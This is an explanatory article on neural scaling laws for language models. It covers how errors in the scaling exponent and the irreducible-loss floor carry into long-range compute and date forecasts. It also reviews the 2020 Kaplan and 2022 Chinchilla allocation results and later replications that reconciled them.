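# Changing scaling exponents and long-range forecasts of AI capability

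## Scaling laws, exponents and how forecasts use them

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI model's prediction error to the model's size and the amount of computation and data used to train it. For language models, the error follows a power law, so multiplying one of these quantities by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. The scaling exponent sets that proportion. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Forecasters usually take an exponent measured on existing models and apply it to far larger amounts of compute, so the estimated date depends on the exponent staying the same at that scale.

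### Loss, parameters and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining it reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

The usual measure of error is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the next is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The pretraining loss is the average over every token in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth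 would score 2.30. Two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obvious problems with comparing laboratories by loss.

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. D is the number of training tokens. Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications, that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use the approximation C ≈ 6ND, counting two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. By this rule, training Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9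 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The power law and its exponent

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss of language models as a pure power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. They noted that the line would have to flatten before the loss reached zero. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will pick next. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put the flattening into the formula, which for compute reads:

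L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. The other term is the reducible loss, in which A sets the height of the curve and a is the scaling exponent. Henighan and colleagues interpret E as an estimate of the data's entropy, or unpredictability, and the reducible loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. On this reading, a better model cannot lower E. E is also hard to estimate because researchers infer it from the same curve as A and a. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful value for natural language even with results from the largest models of the time.

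Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the two things that compute pays for:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A/N^α is the loss due to the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss due to its finite training data. This A is a different constant from the one above. For Chinchilla, their fit gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor, 0.08 comes from size and 0.16 comes from data.

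A compute-optimal model has the values of N and D that give the lowest loss for its compute budget. If every model along the curve is compute-optimal, the two-input formula reduces to the single-input one, with a = αβ/(α + β). With the 2022 values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a is about 0.15.

With exponents this small, reducing the loss takes large increases in input. For an exponent a, ten times the input multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−a), and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times the input (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*).

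| Exponent a | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | 29% | about 100 times |

The 2020 exponent of 0.05 is the slope of the whole loss, while the 2022 exponent of 0.15 is the slope of only the part above the floor. On log-log axes, the slope of the whole loss equals the exponent above the floor multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If a third of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.15 above the floor gives an overall slope of 0.05. The reducible share shrinks as models improve, so a forecaster who leaves out the floor will see the exponent decline even when it has not changed. A forecaster who misestimates the floor will also get the exponent wrong.

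Better methods can change either the constant A or the exponent a, and the difference matters a good deal for long forecasts. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compare methods by a compute multiplier, the factor by which the standard design needs more compute to reach the same loss. They cite the Muon optimizer, a procedure for adjusting parameters during training, as a method that changes the constant, because it saves about the same share of compute at every scale. When a method improves the exponent, the multiplier grows with scale. For one of their own designs it was 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and they project 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. Both kinds of improvement bring forecast dates forward by reducing the compute needed to reach a target. A constant saving reduces it by the same factor for every target, while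 a better exponent reduces it by a larger factor the further away the target is.

### From calendar time to a capability

To turn a scaling law into a forecast, forecasters estimate compute from calendar time, effective compute from compute, loss from effective compute, task performance from loss, and a date or a risk from task performance. The research group Epoch AI included nearly all of these steps in its 2023 Direct Approach model, which estimates when AI will become transformative, meaning that its wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

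Compute grows because developers spend more and each dollar buys more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. These rates follow no law and can change. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, for example, grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Longer training runs have also increased compute, and Epoch AI estimates in a separate analysis that they will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

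Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method matches an old method's result with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is three. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 60,000 times less than Chinchilla, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models. It is not known how far the total applies to frontier models.

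The scaling law itself, including its exponent, describes the step from effective compute to loss. Developers often need only this step. They train small pilot models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of the big run. This can work well. Chen and colleagues trained a model with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run, and its loss matched the prediction. But if compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of eight covers only about fifteen months, while long-range forecasts extend the curve for a decade or more.

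*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the extension of scaling laws from loss to task performance as substantially noisier and less reliable than the laws for loss. A common approach is to assume that a test score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising from chance to a ceiling as loss falls. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions in this approach, that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and that the logistic curve is the right one. Some researchers instead forecast test results directly from training FLOP, as in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025).

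Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models with public parameters, capability scores at a given loss still rose about half as fast as the frontier of such models. So a curve fitted two years ago to predict performance from loss will probably understate what a model with a given loss can do today.

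To forecast a date, a forecaster has to choose a performance threshold. Epoch AI based its threshold on how much text a judge must read to tell the model's work from a human expert's. The lower the reducible loss, the more text the judge needs. Epoch AI anchored the default threshold to the length of a typical scientific manuscript, with 80% of the probability between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The scaling law converts the threshold into the effective compute required, and AI counts as transformative in the first year in which available effective compute exceeds that amount. The published defaults gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, which Epoch AI presented as the output of an extrapolation and not as its considered view. A risk estimate can use the same method with a dangerous ability as the threshold, but it also needs a judgement about how likely harm is once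 systems have that ability.

As is typical of such forecasts, the model allows for uncertainty about the values of the exponents but not for the possibility that they change over time. Each simulated future draws its own α and β from bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05 and keeps them to the end. Growth in spending and in algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, slows as each approaches a limit.

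Other kinds of forecast put their fixed assumption elsewhere in the chain:

| Kind of forecast | What it holds constant | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a larger model, from pilot runs | Exponent, floor and height of the curve for one model family | Compute |
| Year in which compute passes a requirement | Exponents | Spending, hardware and methods |
| Test score from loss | The curve linking loss to score | Loss |
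| Line through past scores by date | Improvement per year | Only the date |
| Feedback from AI into AI research | Strength of each step in the feedback | Improvement per year |

Forecasters can extend a line through past scores without using an exponent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one such series of scores, the time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. But the yearly improvement in any such series combines the effects of the whole chain, so forecasters who hold it constant are assuming either that no link changes or that the changes cancel out.

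Forecasts that include feedback do not assume a constant yearly rate of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and makes AI more capable still. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how strong each step is, and Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could plausibly slow it.

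### Exponent and trend rate

The exponent is improvement per unit of input. The trend rate is improvement per year. People often talk about one when their evidence concerns the other, partly because the two are tied together by a simple product:

yearly fall in log reducible loss = a × yearly growth in log effective compute

Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and the exponent a is 0.05. Reducible loss then falls 11% a year. It would fall 21% a year if the exponent doubled to 0.10, or if the exponent stayed at 0.05 and effective compute grew a hundredfold a year through either more spending or better methods. These three cases, a higher exponent, more spending and better methods, would look identical on a chart of loss against date, but the trends would continue very differently. Budgets limit growth in spending, and a backlog of good ideas can run out, but a higher exponent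 gives a larger percentage reduction in loss from each tenfold increase in compute for as long as it holds.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes this change in the trend rate to OpenAI scaling up pretraining again after a two-year lull and applying the research that had accumulated in the meantime, neither of which would require a new exponent. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

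That chart would help but would not be conclusive, because later models also use better methods, and a line through models from different years mixes the effects of compute and methods. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew fivefold a year, the line would have a slope of 0.10 even though each year's recipe had an exponent of 0.05. To isolate the exponent, researchers have to train models of several sizes with one recipe.

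Even then, the exponent holds only over some range. Zhao and Ren describe a power law as the middle stretch of a longer curve, between a plateau where the model has too little data to beat a best guess and a floor where nothing is left to learn. A regime is a range of scale or conditions over which one exponent holds. A break is a point at which the exponent, or a trend rate, changes from one value to another. Drift is a gradual change with no such point, and it is easy to miss because any short piece of a gentle curve looks almost straight. Hoffmann and colleagues found drift in their own data when they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their curve of lowest loss against compute, and the lines gave different predictions for larger models. They left the curvature out of their analysis and recommended it for future work.

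## How an error in the exponent carries into a forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted three lines to different parts of one curve, and the lines gave different predictions for larger models. How much such a disagreement matters depends on the quantity being forecast. An error in the exponent that barely changes a forecast of loss can change a forecast of compute more than thirtyfold and a forecast date by a year or two.

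### From exponent to loss, compute and date

If the largest pilot run has a reducible loss of R and the exponent is a, a run with 10^k times as much compute has a reducible loss of R × 10^(−ak). A forecaster whose exponent is too high by δ will predict R × 10^(−(a+δ)k), so the true value is 10^(δk) times the forecast. With δ = 0.01 and k = 6, that factor is 10^0.06, which means the reducible loss is about 15% higher than forecast.

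The same error is hard to see on a chart of total loss. About 0.25 of Chinchilla's fitted loss of 1.94 is reducible. If further scaling halved the reducible part to 0.125, a 15% error in that part would be 0.019, or 1% of the total.

For compute, the formula has to run the other way. Dividing the reducible loss by r takes r^(1/a) times the compute, which is log₁₀(r)/a orders of magnitude. To get a date, divide again by g, the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year:

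years = log₁₀(r) / (a × g)

The table assumes for illustration that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so g = 1.

| Exponent a | Compute to halve reducible loss | Years to halve it | Years to cut it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 34 million times | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.06 | about 100,000 times | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Lowering the exponent from 0.05 to 0.04 multiplies the compute required by 32 but delays the forecast date by only a year and a half. The delay is short because compute grows exponentially, so each further factor of ten takes one more year, however much is already required. If compute rose by the same amount every year instead, 32 times the compute would take roughly 32 times as long. A forecast date is therefore robust to an error in the exponent only to the extent that compute can be relied on to keep growing exponentially.

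The effect on a forecast depends on the proportional error in the exponent. An error of 0.01 is 20% of an exponent of 0.05 but only 7% of an exponent of 0.15, which is about what the 2022 Chinchilla fit implies. As the exponent rises from 0.14 to 0.16, the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss falls only from about 140-fold to 76-fold. The error in years is larger for more ambitious targets, as the last column of the table shows, because the delay is a fixed percentage of a longer wait.

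Errors in the exponent also shift the forecast date asymmetrically. An exponent 0.01 below the central value delays the halving by 1.5 years, while one 0.01 above it brings the halving forward by 1.0 year. For errors of 0.02, the delay is 4.0 years and the advance is 1.7. A forecaster who thinks the exponent is equally likely to fall above or below the central value should therefore still allow for longer delays than advances. The delay grows without limit as the exponent approaches zero, but a higher exponent can bring the date forward only by a limited amount.

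Since a and g enter the formula only as a product, an error in input growth, measured in orders of magnitude, affects the forecast as much as an equal proportional error in the exponent. Cutting g by 20%, from 1.0 to 0.8, means growth of 6.3-fold a year instead of tenfold. This lengthens the halving time to 7.5 years, as an exponent of 0.04 does. A 20% difference in g is well within the range of current disagreement. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute would give a halving time of 8.6 years with no gains in efficiency. Adding the 1.9-fold yearly efficiency gain from Patel and Han's small-model experiments reduces it to 6.2 years. A forecaster who spends far more time on the exponent than on algorithmic progress is probably dividing the time badly.

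### How pilot runs produce the error

Even a careful measurement of the exponent can easily be off by 0.01. Zhao and Ren illustrate the problem with synthetic pilot runs. They fit a power law to the reducible loss, extend it to a larger run and draw an approximate 90% band around the line. The band widens with logarithmic distance from the pilots, as expected from the 10^(δk) rule. This is a best case, because they hold the floor fixed and assume that the power law continues.

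Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derive how far a mistake in a single measurement travels. When a researcher fits a straight line to the logarithms of compute and reducible loss, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight on pilot run j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where K is the number of pilot scales, u_j is the logarithm of the compute at scale j, ū is the average of those logarithms, u* is the logarithm of the target and S is the sum of the squared distances of the pilots from ū. For four equally spaced scales and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights are −½, 0, ½ and 1. An error in the second run has no effect on the forecast, and an error in the largest passes through in full.

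Longer extrapolations raise the weights. If the four pilots span one and a half orders of magnitude and the target lies six orders beyond the largest, the weight on the largest run is 4.3. Overstating that run's reducible loss by 4% then lowers the fitted exponent by 0.01 and raises the forecast by about 18%. This is slightly more than the earlier 15% because the fitted line pivots near the middle of the pilot range, which is further from the target than the largest run is. With Chinchilla's proportions, 4% of the reducible loss is 0.01 out of a total loss of 1.94, so overstating the largest run's total loss by half a percent is enough to lower the exponent from 0.05 to 0.04. Spreading the same four runs over three orders of magnitude would halve the error in the exponent.

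### Why the floor and the exponent are hard to separate

Those calculations treat the irreducible loss as known. In practice researchers estimate it from the same runs, and any mistake in the floor turns into a mistake in the exponent. If they set the floor too high, the loss left above it is too small. A given fall in loss is then a larger proportion of what remains, so the exponent looks steeper. For a floor that is too high by ε, the apparent exponent near a run with reducible loss R is

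a × R/(R − ε)

Suppose the true exponent is 0.05, the loss floor is 1.69, and the largest pilot run has 0.25 of reducible loss. A researcher who estimated the floor at 1.628 would find an exponent of 0.04, and one who estimated it at 1.732 would find 0.06. An error of less than 4% in the floor is therefore enough to produce the full range of exponents in the running example.

The pilot runs would do little to settle the matter. All three curves have the same loss and the same slope at the largest pilot run, and over the two orders of magnitude below it they never differ by more than about 0.003. Further out they part company. With tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, they reach three target losses after the following numbers of years:

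| Floor | Exponent | Years to a loss of 1.815 | Years to 1.75 | Years to 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.628 | 0.04 | 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.690 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 12 | 16 |
| 1.732 | 0.06 | 6.6 | 18 | never |

Here the lowest exponent gives the earliest date, the reverse of the order in the first table, because it is paired with a lower floor, which leaves more loss to remove. The first table is right for a forecaster who knows the floor. If a forecaster is unsure of the exponent mainly because the floor is uncertain, they should vary the two together, since varying the exponent alone can get the direction of the error wrong.

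*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) explains the confusion mathematically. Over a short range of scales, a power law is almost a constant plus a straight line in the logarithm of compute. No fitting method can separate that constant from the floor, so the only evidence about the floor is the slight bend away from the straight line. In the example above, the bend is about 0.002 over one order of magnitude and 0.007 over two. It grows roughly with the square of the logarithmic range, so the paper recommends spreading pilot runs more widely.

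*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the scaling law for six models from Pythia, a public family of language models trained on 300 billion tokens each. Leaving out the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and the fit error by almost a factor of ten.

Many developers train every pilot model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. Model size and data then increase in proportion, so fitting a formula with a separate term for each cannot determine which one reduced the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that varying the ratio makes it possible to separate the two effects.

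### How far equally good fits disagree

Lourie and colleagues tested how much an extrapolation depends on which pilot runs it is fitted to. They trained small language models on educational web text with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the best loss at each combination of model size and amount of data. They compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged further out. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the estimated loss floor, which "varies wildly" from sample to sample. Far enough out, comparing two extrapolated curves amounts to comparing their estimated floors, which the researchers consider unreliable until the loss begins to level off.

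Small-scale laws can still be useful. The law fitted using the full search, with more than 800 settings at each of the four sizes, predicted the loss of models with 268 million parameters to within about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that corrects for differences in tokenization. Those models are eight times the size of the largest in the fit and took about 64 times the compute. A long-range forecast relies on the law holding over a much larger increase in scale.

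The floor can also affect practical choices. The same team compared two placements for the normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size. Pre-norm puts them before each main operation and post-norm puts them after it. The team fitted both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested. When each design had its own floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger scale, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. The team favoured pre-norm, partly because of its lead at the tested sizes and partly because post-norm was harder to tune.

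Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts can differ when they come from fits that match the same pilot runs well. They took four published sets of runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3, each with 81 to 149 models. They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula to each set by the usual method, then searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well. For each set, they compared the fits with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set, these two fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach a target loss.

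At tenfold growth a year, those factors correspond to 1.1 to 2.2 years, on an extrapolation of only two and a half orders of magnitude. Some of the spread is avoidable, because the usual method often doesn't reach the best fit. On the four sets, its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But the method Mlodozeniec and Frei used to search for the extremes can miss some, so the true ranges could be wider.

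### A break costs only what lies beyond it

A wrong slope makes the forecast worse from the first run beyond the pilots, while a break in the exponent has no effect until compute passes it. Suppose the exponent is 0.05 for the first b orders of magnitude beyond the pilots and 0.04 after that. If the forecast assumes 0.05 throughout, the actual reducible loss after k orders of magnitude (k > b) exceeds the forecast by a factor of 10^(0.01(k − b)), so the error depends only on how far compute has gone past the break.

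The delay follows the same pattern. With a constant exponent of 0.05 the halving takes 6.0 years. If the exponent drops to 0.04, every year that remained at the break takes 25% longer:

| Where the exponent drops | Years to halve, if it drops to 0.04 | Years to halve, if it drops to 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| At the largest pilot run | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| After 3 orders of magnitude | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| After 5 orders of magnitude | 6.3 | 7.0 |
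| Beyond the target | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A mild early break can therefore change a forecast about as much as a severe late one. A break that ruins a ten-year forecast may leave a two-year forecast unaffected. Slower growth in inputs has the same effect from the year it begins, and the two effects multiply. If the exponent dropped to 0.04 after three years and growth slowed to 6.3-fold at the same time, the halving would take 7.7 years.

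More pilot runs, or more precise ones, narrow the estimate of the slope, but they carry no direct information about a break at a scale nobody has reached. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the standard check, which is to hold some larger runs out of the fit and see whether the curve predicts them. Zhao and Ren add that a trend in the fit's errors can reveal a changing slope or floor before anyone commits a larger budget. Both checks cover only scales up to the largest available run. In Delphi, one of the four sets that Mlodozeniec and Frei used, the held-out runs reach about 300 times the compute of the fitted ones. That is a demanding test, but it covers only two and a half of the six orders of magnitude in the running example. A drop in the exponent to 0.04 just past that range would still delay the halving by 0.9 years, and a drop to 0.025 would delay it by 3.5 years.

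Researchers can mistake a break inside the pilot range for a floor, since both make the curve flatten. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic example in which the loss has no floor and the exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. They drew ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, added 2% noise and fitted the standard single power law with a floor. Two fits within 1% of the best one differed 75-fold in the compute needed for a given loss at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At that scale, all such fits predict losses between 0.12 and 0.24. The formula that generated the data gives 0.045, so every one of these forecasts is too pessimistic.

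## The exponents of 2020 and their correction in 2022

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a set of scaling laws that shaped the design of large language models for two years. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study contradicted their main recommendation, and in 2024 a replication found that one of the Chinchilla study's fits was wrong. Researchers have since traced both errors to particular choices in counting, training and curve fitting.

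### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind most current language models, with sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They left the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts because the losses of models with different depths then fell on one line when plotted against size. In their pure power laws, loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 in model size, 0.095 in data and 0.050 in compute.

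Their advice to developers rested on another exponent, which describes how the size of a compute-optimal model grows with the budget:

N ∝ C^p

The allocation exponent p means that the best model size N grows as C^p, where C is training compute. Since C is roughly 6ND, the training data D has to grow as C^(1−p). Kaplan and colleagues found p = 0.73, so a developer with a thousand times the compute should train a model 155 times as large on only 6.5 times as much data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." The next generation of models fitted this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

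"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledged that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows as slowly as the paper recommended, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the minimum that the law for data allows. The paper estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and said the laws should break down at or before that point. Two years later, Chinchilla was trained with about two-thirds of that compute. By then, the paper's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data had already proved wrong for unrelated reasons.

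### Chinchilla's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the allocation exponent p in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different durations and picked the run with the lowest loss at every level of compute, which gave p = 0.50. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because small models were limited by their size and large ones by their short training. The best sizes for the nine budgets gave p = 0.49. Finally, they fitted the formula with separate terms for size and data to all the final losses, and derived p = 0.46 from its exponents.

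On these estimates, model size and training data should each grow roughly 32-fold for a thousandfold increase in compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays about constant. Under the 2020 law, it would have fallen 24-fold.

The team tested the two laws at a budget of 10^21 FLOP, where the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and about 2.8 billion under theirs. They trained both models, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Then they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022. Better allocation of compute was only part of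 the surprise, because Gopher's score was already above the group's forecast of 57.1% for June 2022.

### The replication

The third method gave a slightly lower exponent than the other two, and the difference matters at scale. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, but the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published scatter plot, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour.

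The original formula fitted the reconstructed points badly, and its confidence interval for p, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required an estimated 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors then explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding also worsened the fit. The published β was 0.28, but the value in the paper's source file was 0.2849. That difference alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

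The replication's main fit excludes five runs that had very little data for their model size and unusually high losses. The table compares this fit with the original, using the unrounded values, and with a fit that includes those five runs. The last two rows follow from a = αβ/(α + β).

| | Original fit | Refit | Refit with the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
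| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| Scaling exponent a | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.196 |
| Compute for a tenfold cut in reducible loss | 2.9 million times | 410,000 times | 130,000 times |

The refit cuts the estimated compute needed for a tenfold reduction by a factor of seven. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the reduction comes about ten months earlier. The change also affects any timeline model that takes its α and β from Chinchilla.

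But the refit also raises the floor, so a tenfold cut in reducible loss no longer ends at the same loss. For a fixed target the comparison comes out the other way. This table gives the compute at which a compute-optimal model would reach each loss:

| Target loss | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 2.10 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| 2.00 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
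| 1.90 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 1.80 | 7.2 × 10^25 | never |

The two fits nearly agree around 10^21 FLOP, where the study had plenty of runs. But the refit's estimate of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.90 is 21 times the other fit's, even though the refit has the higher exponent.

The refit is the better of the two because it matches 90% of the reconstructed points more closely and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Its β is still uncertain, since restoring five excluded runs out of 245 changes it by more than four times its standard error of 0.02. Besiroglu and colleagues also calculate that their fit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained on 10^26 FLOP or more.

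Outsiders can rarely check a fit like this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which quantified a law. Only 28 of the 51 described how they had fitted the curve, 19 supplied analysis code, and 17 released scores or saved models. Most of the papers that reported how many data points went into each law used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond its data a law remains accurate.

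### Why the 2020 and 2022 results differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate for the larger gap, between allocation exponents of 0.73 and 0.50, which an unfinished curve fit does not explain. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. The 2020 team had used one long schedule for every model, so short runs stopped before the learning rate had come down.

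Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the 2020 result and then changing one thing at a time. They did more than 900 training runs on two sets of web text, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last returns to a constant learning rate after warm-up.

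| Method | p on OpenWebText2 | p on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) left this layer and the embeddings out of its compute estimates. Omitting the output layer hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest models tested it lowers the compute estimate by roughly 90%.

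Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models should have finished training before then, but they needed extra data to complete the warm-up. This made the best amount of data look too high at small compute budgets, so it seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The rest of the growth in compute was then attributed to model size, which made p too high.

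The last correction concerns batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The 2020 batches held about half a million tokens, so the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and corrected for it, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the 0.73 they recommended. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they used tuned settings but restored the other two errors.

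Learning-rate decay, originally suspected as the cause of the discrepancy, changed p by only 0.03, and the tuned models matched Chinchilla's exponent without it. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split between model size and data.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by algebra. They assumed Chinchilla's fitted formula was true, used it to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 size range, and analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The allocation exponent p was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla values and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, for which p was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

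The two teams disagree about how much is left to explain. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem and arrived near the adjusted exponent of 0.73, not the raw 0.88. A single change in counting and a series of corrections can both give a value close to 0.73, so matching it is fairly weak evidence for either explanation. Porian and colleagues' step-by-step reproduction is more convincing because it also recovers the raw exponent.

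All these mistakes have less effect as models grow, so they change the slope of the fitted line on log-log axes, and that error carries into every extrapolation. A mistake that raised every model's reducible loss by the same percentage would shift the line without changing its slope.

### Tuning at small scale

Lourie and colleagues studied how much tuning small models need to yield an accurate scaling law. They fitted laws to their four smallest model sizes, using the best of a varying number of random settings at each size. With 4 settings per size they could see no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 they could see a law but only estimate it imprecisely, and they needed 256 for an accurate estimate. Small models need a longer search than larger ones because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within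 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

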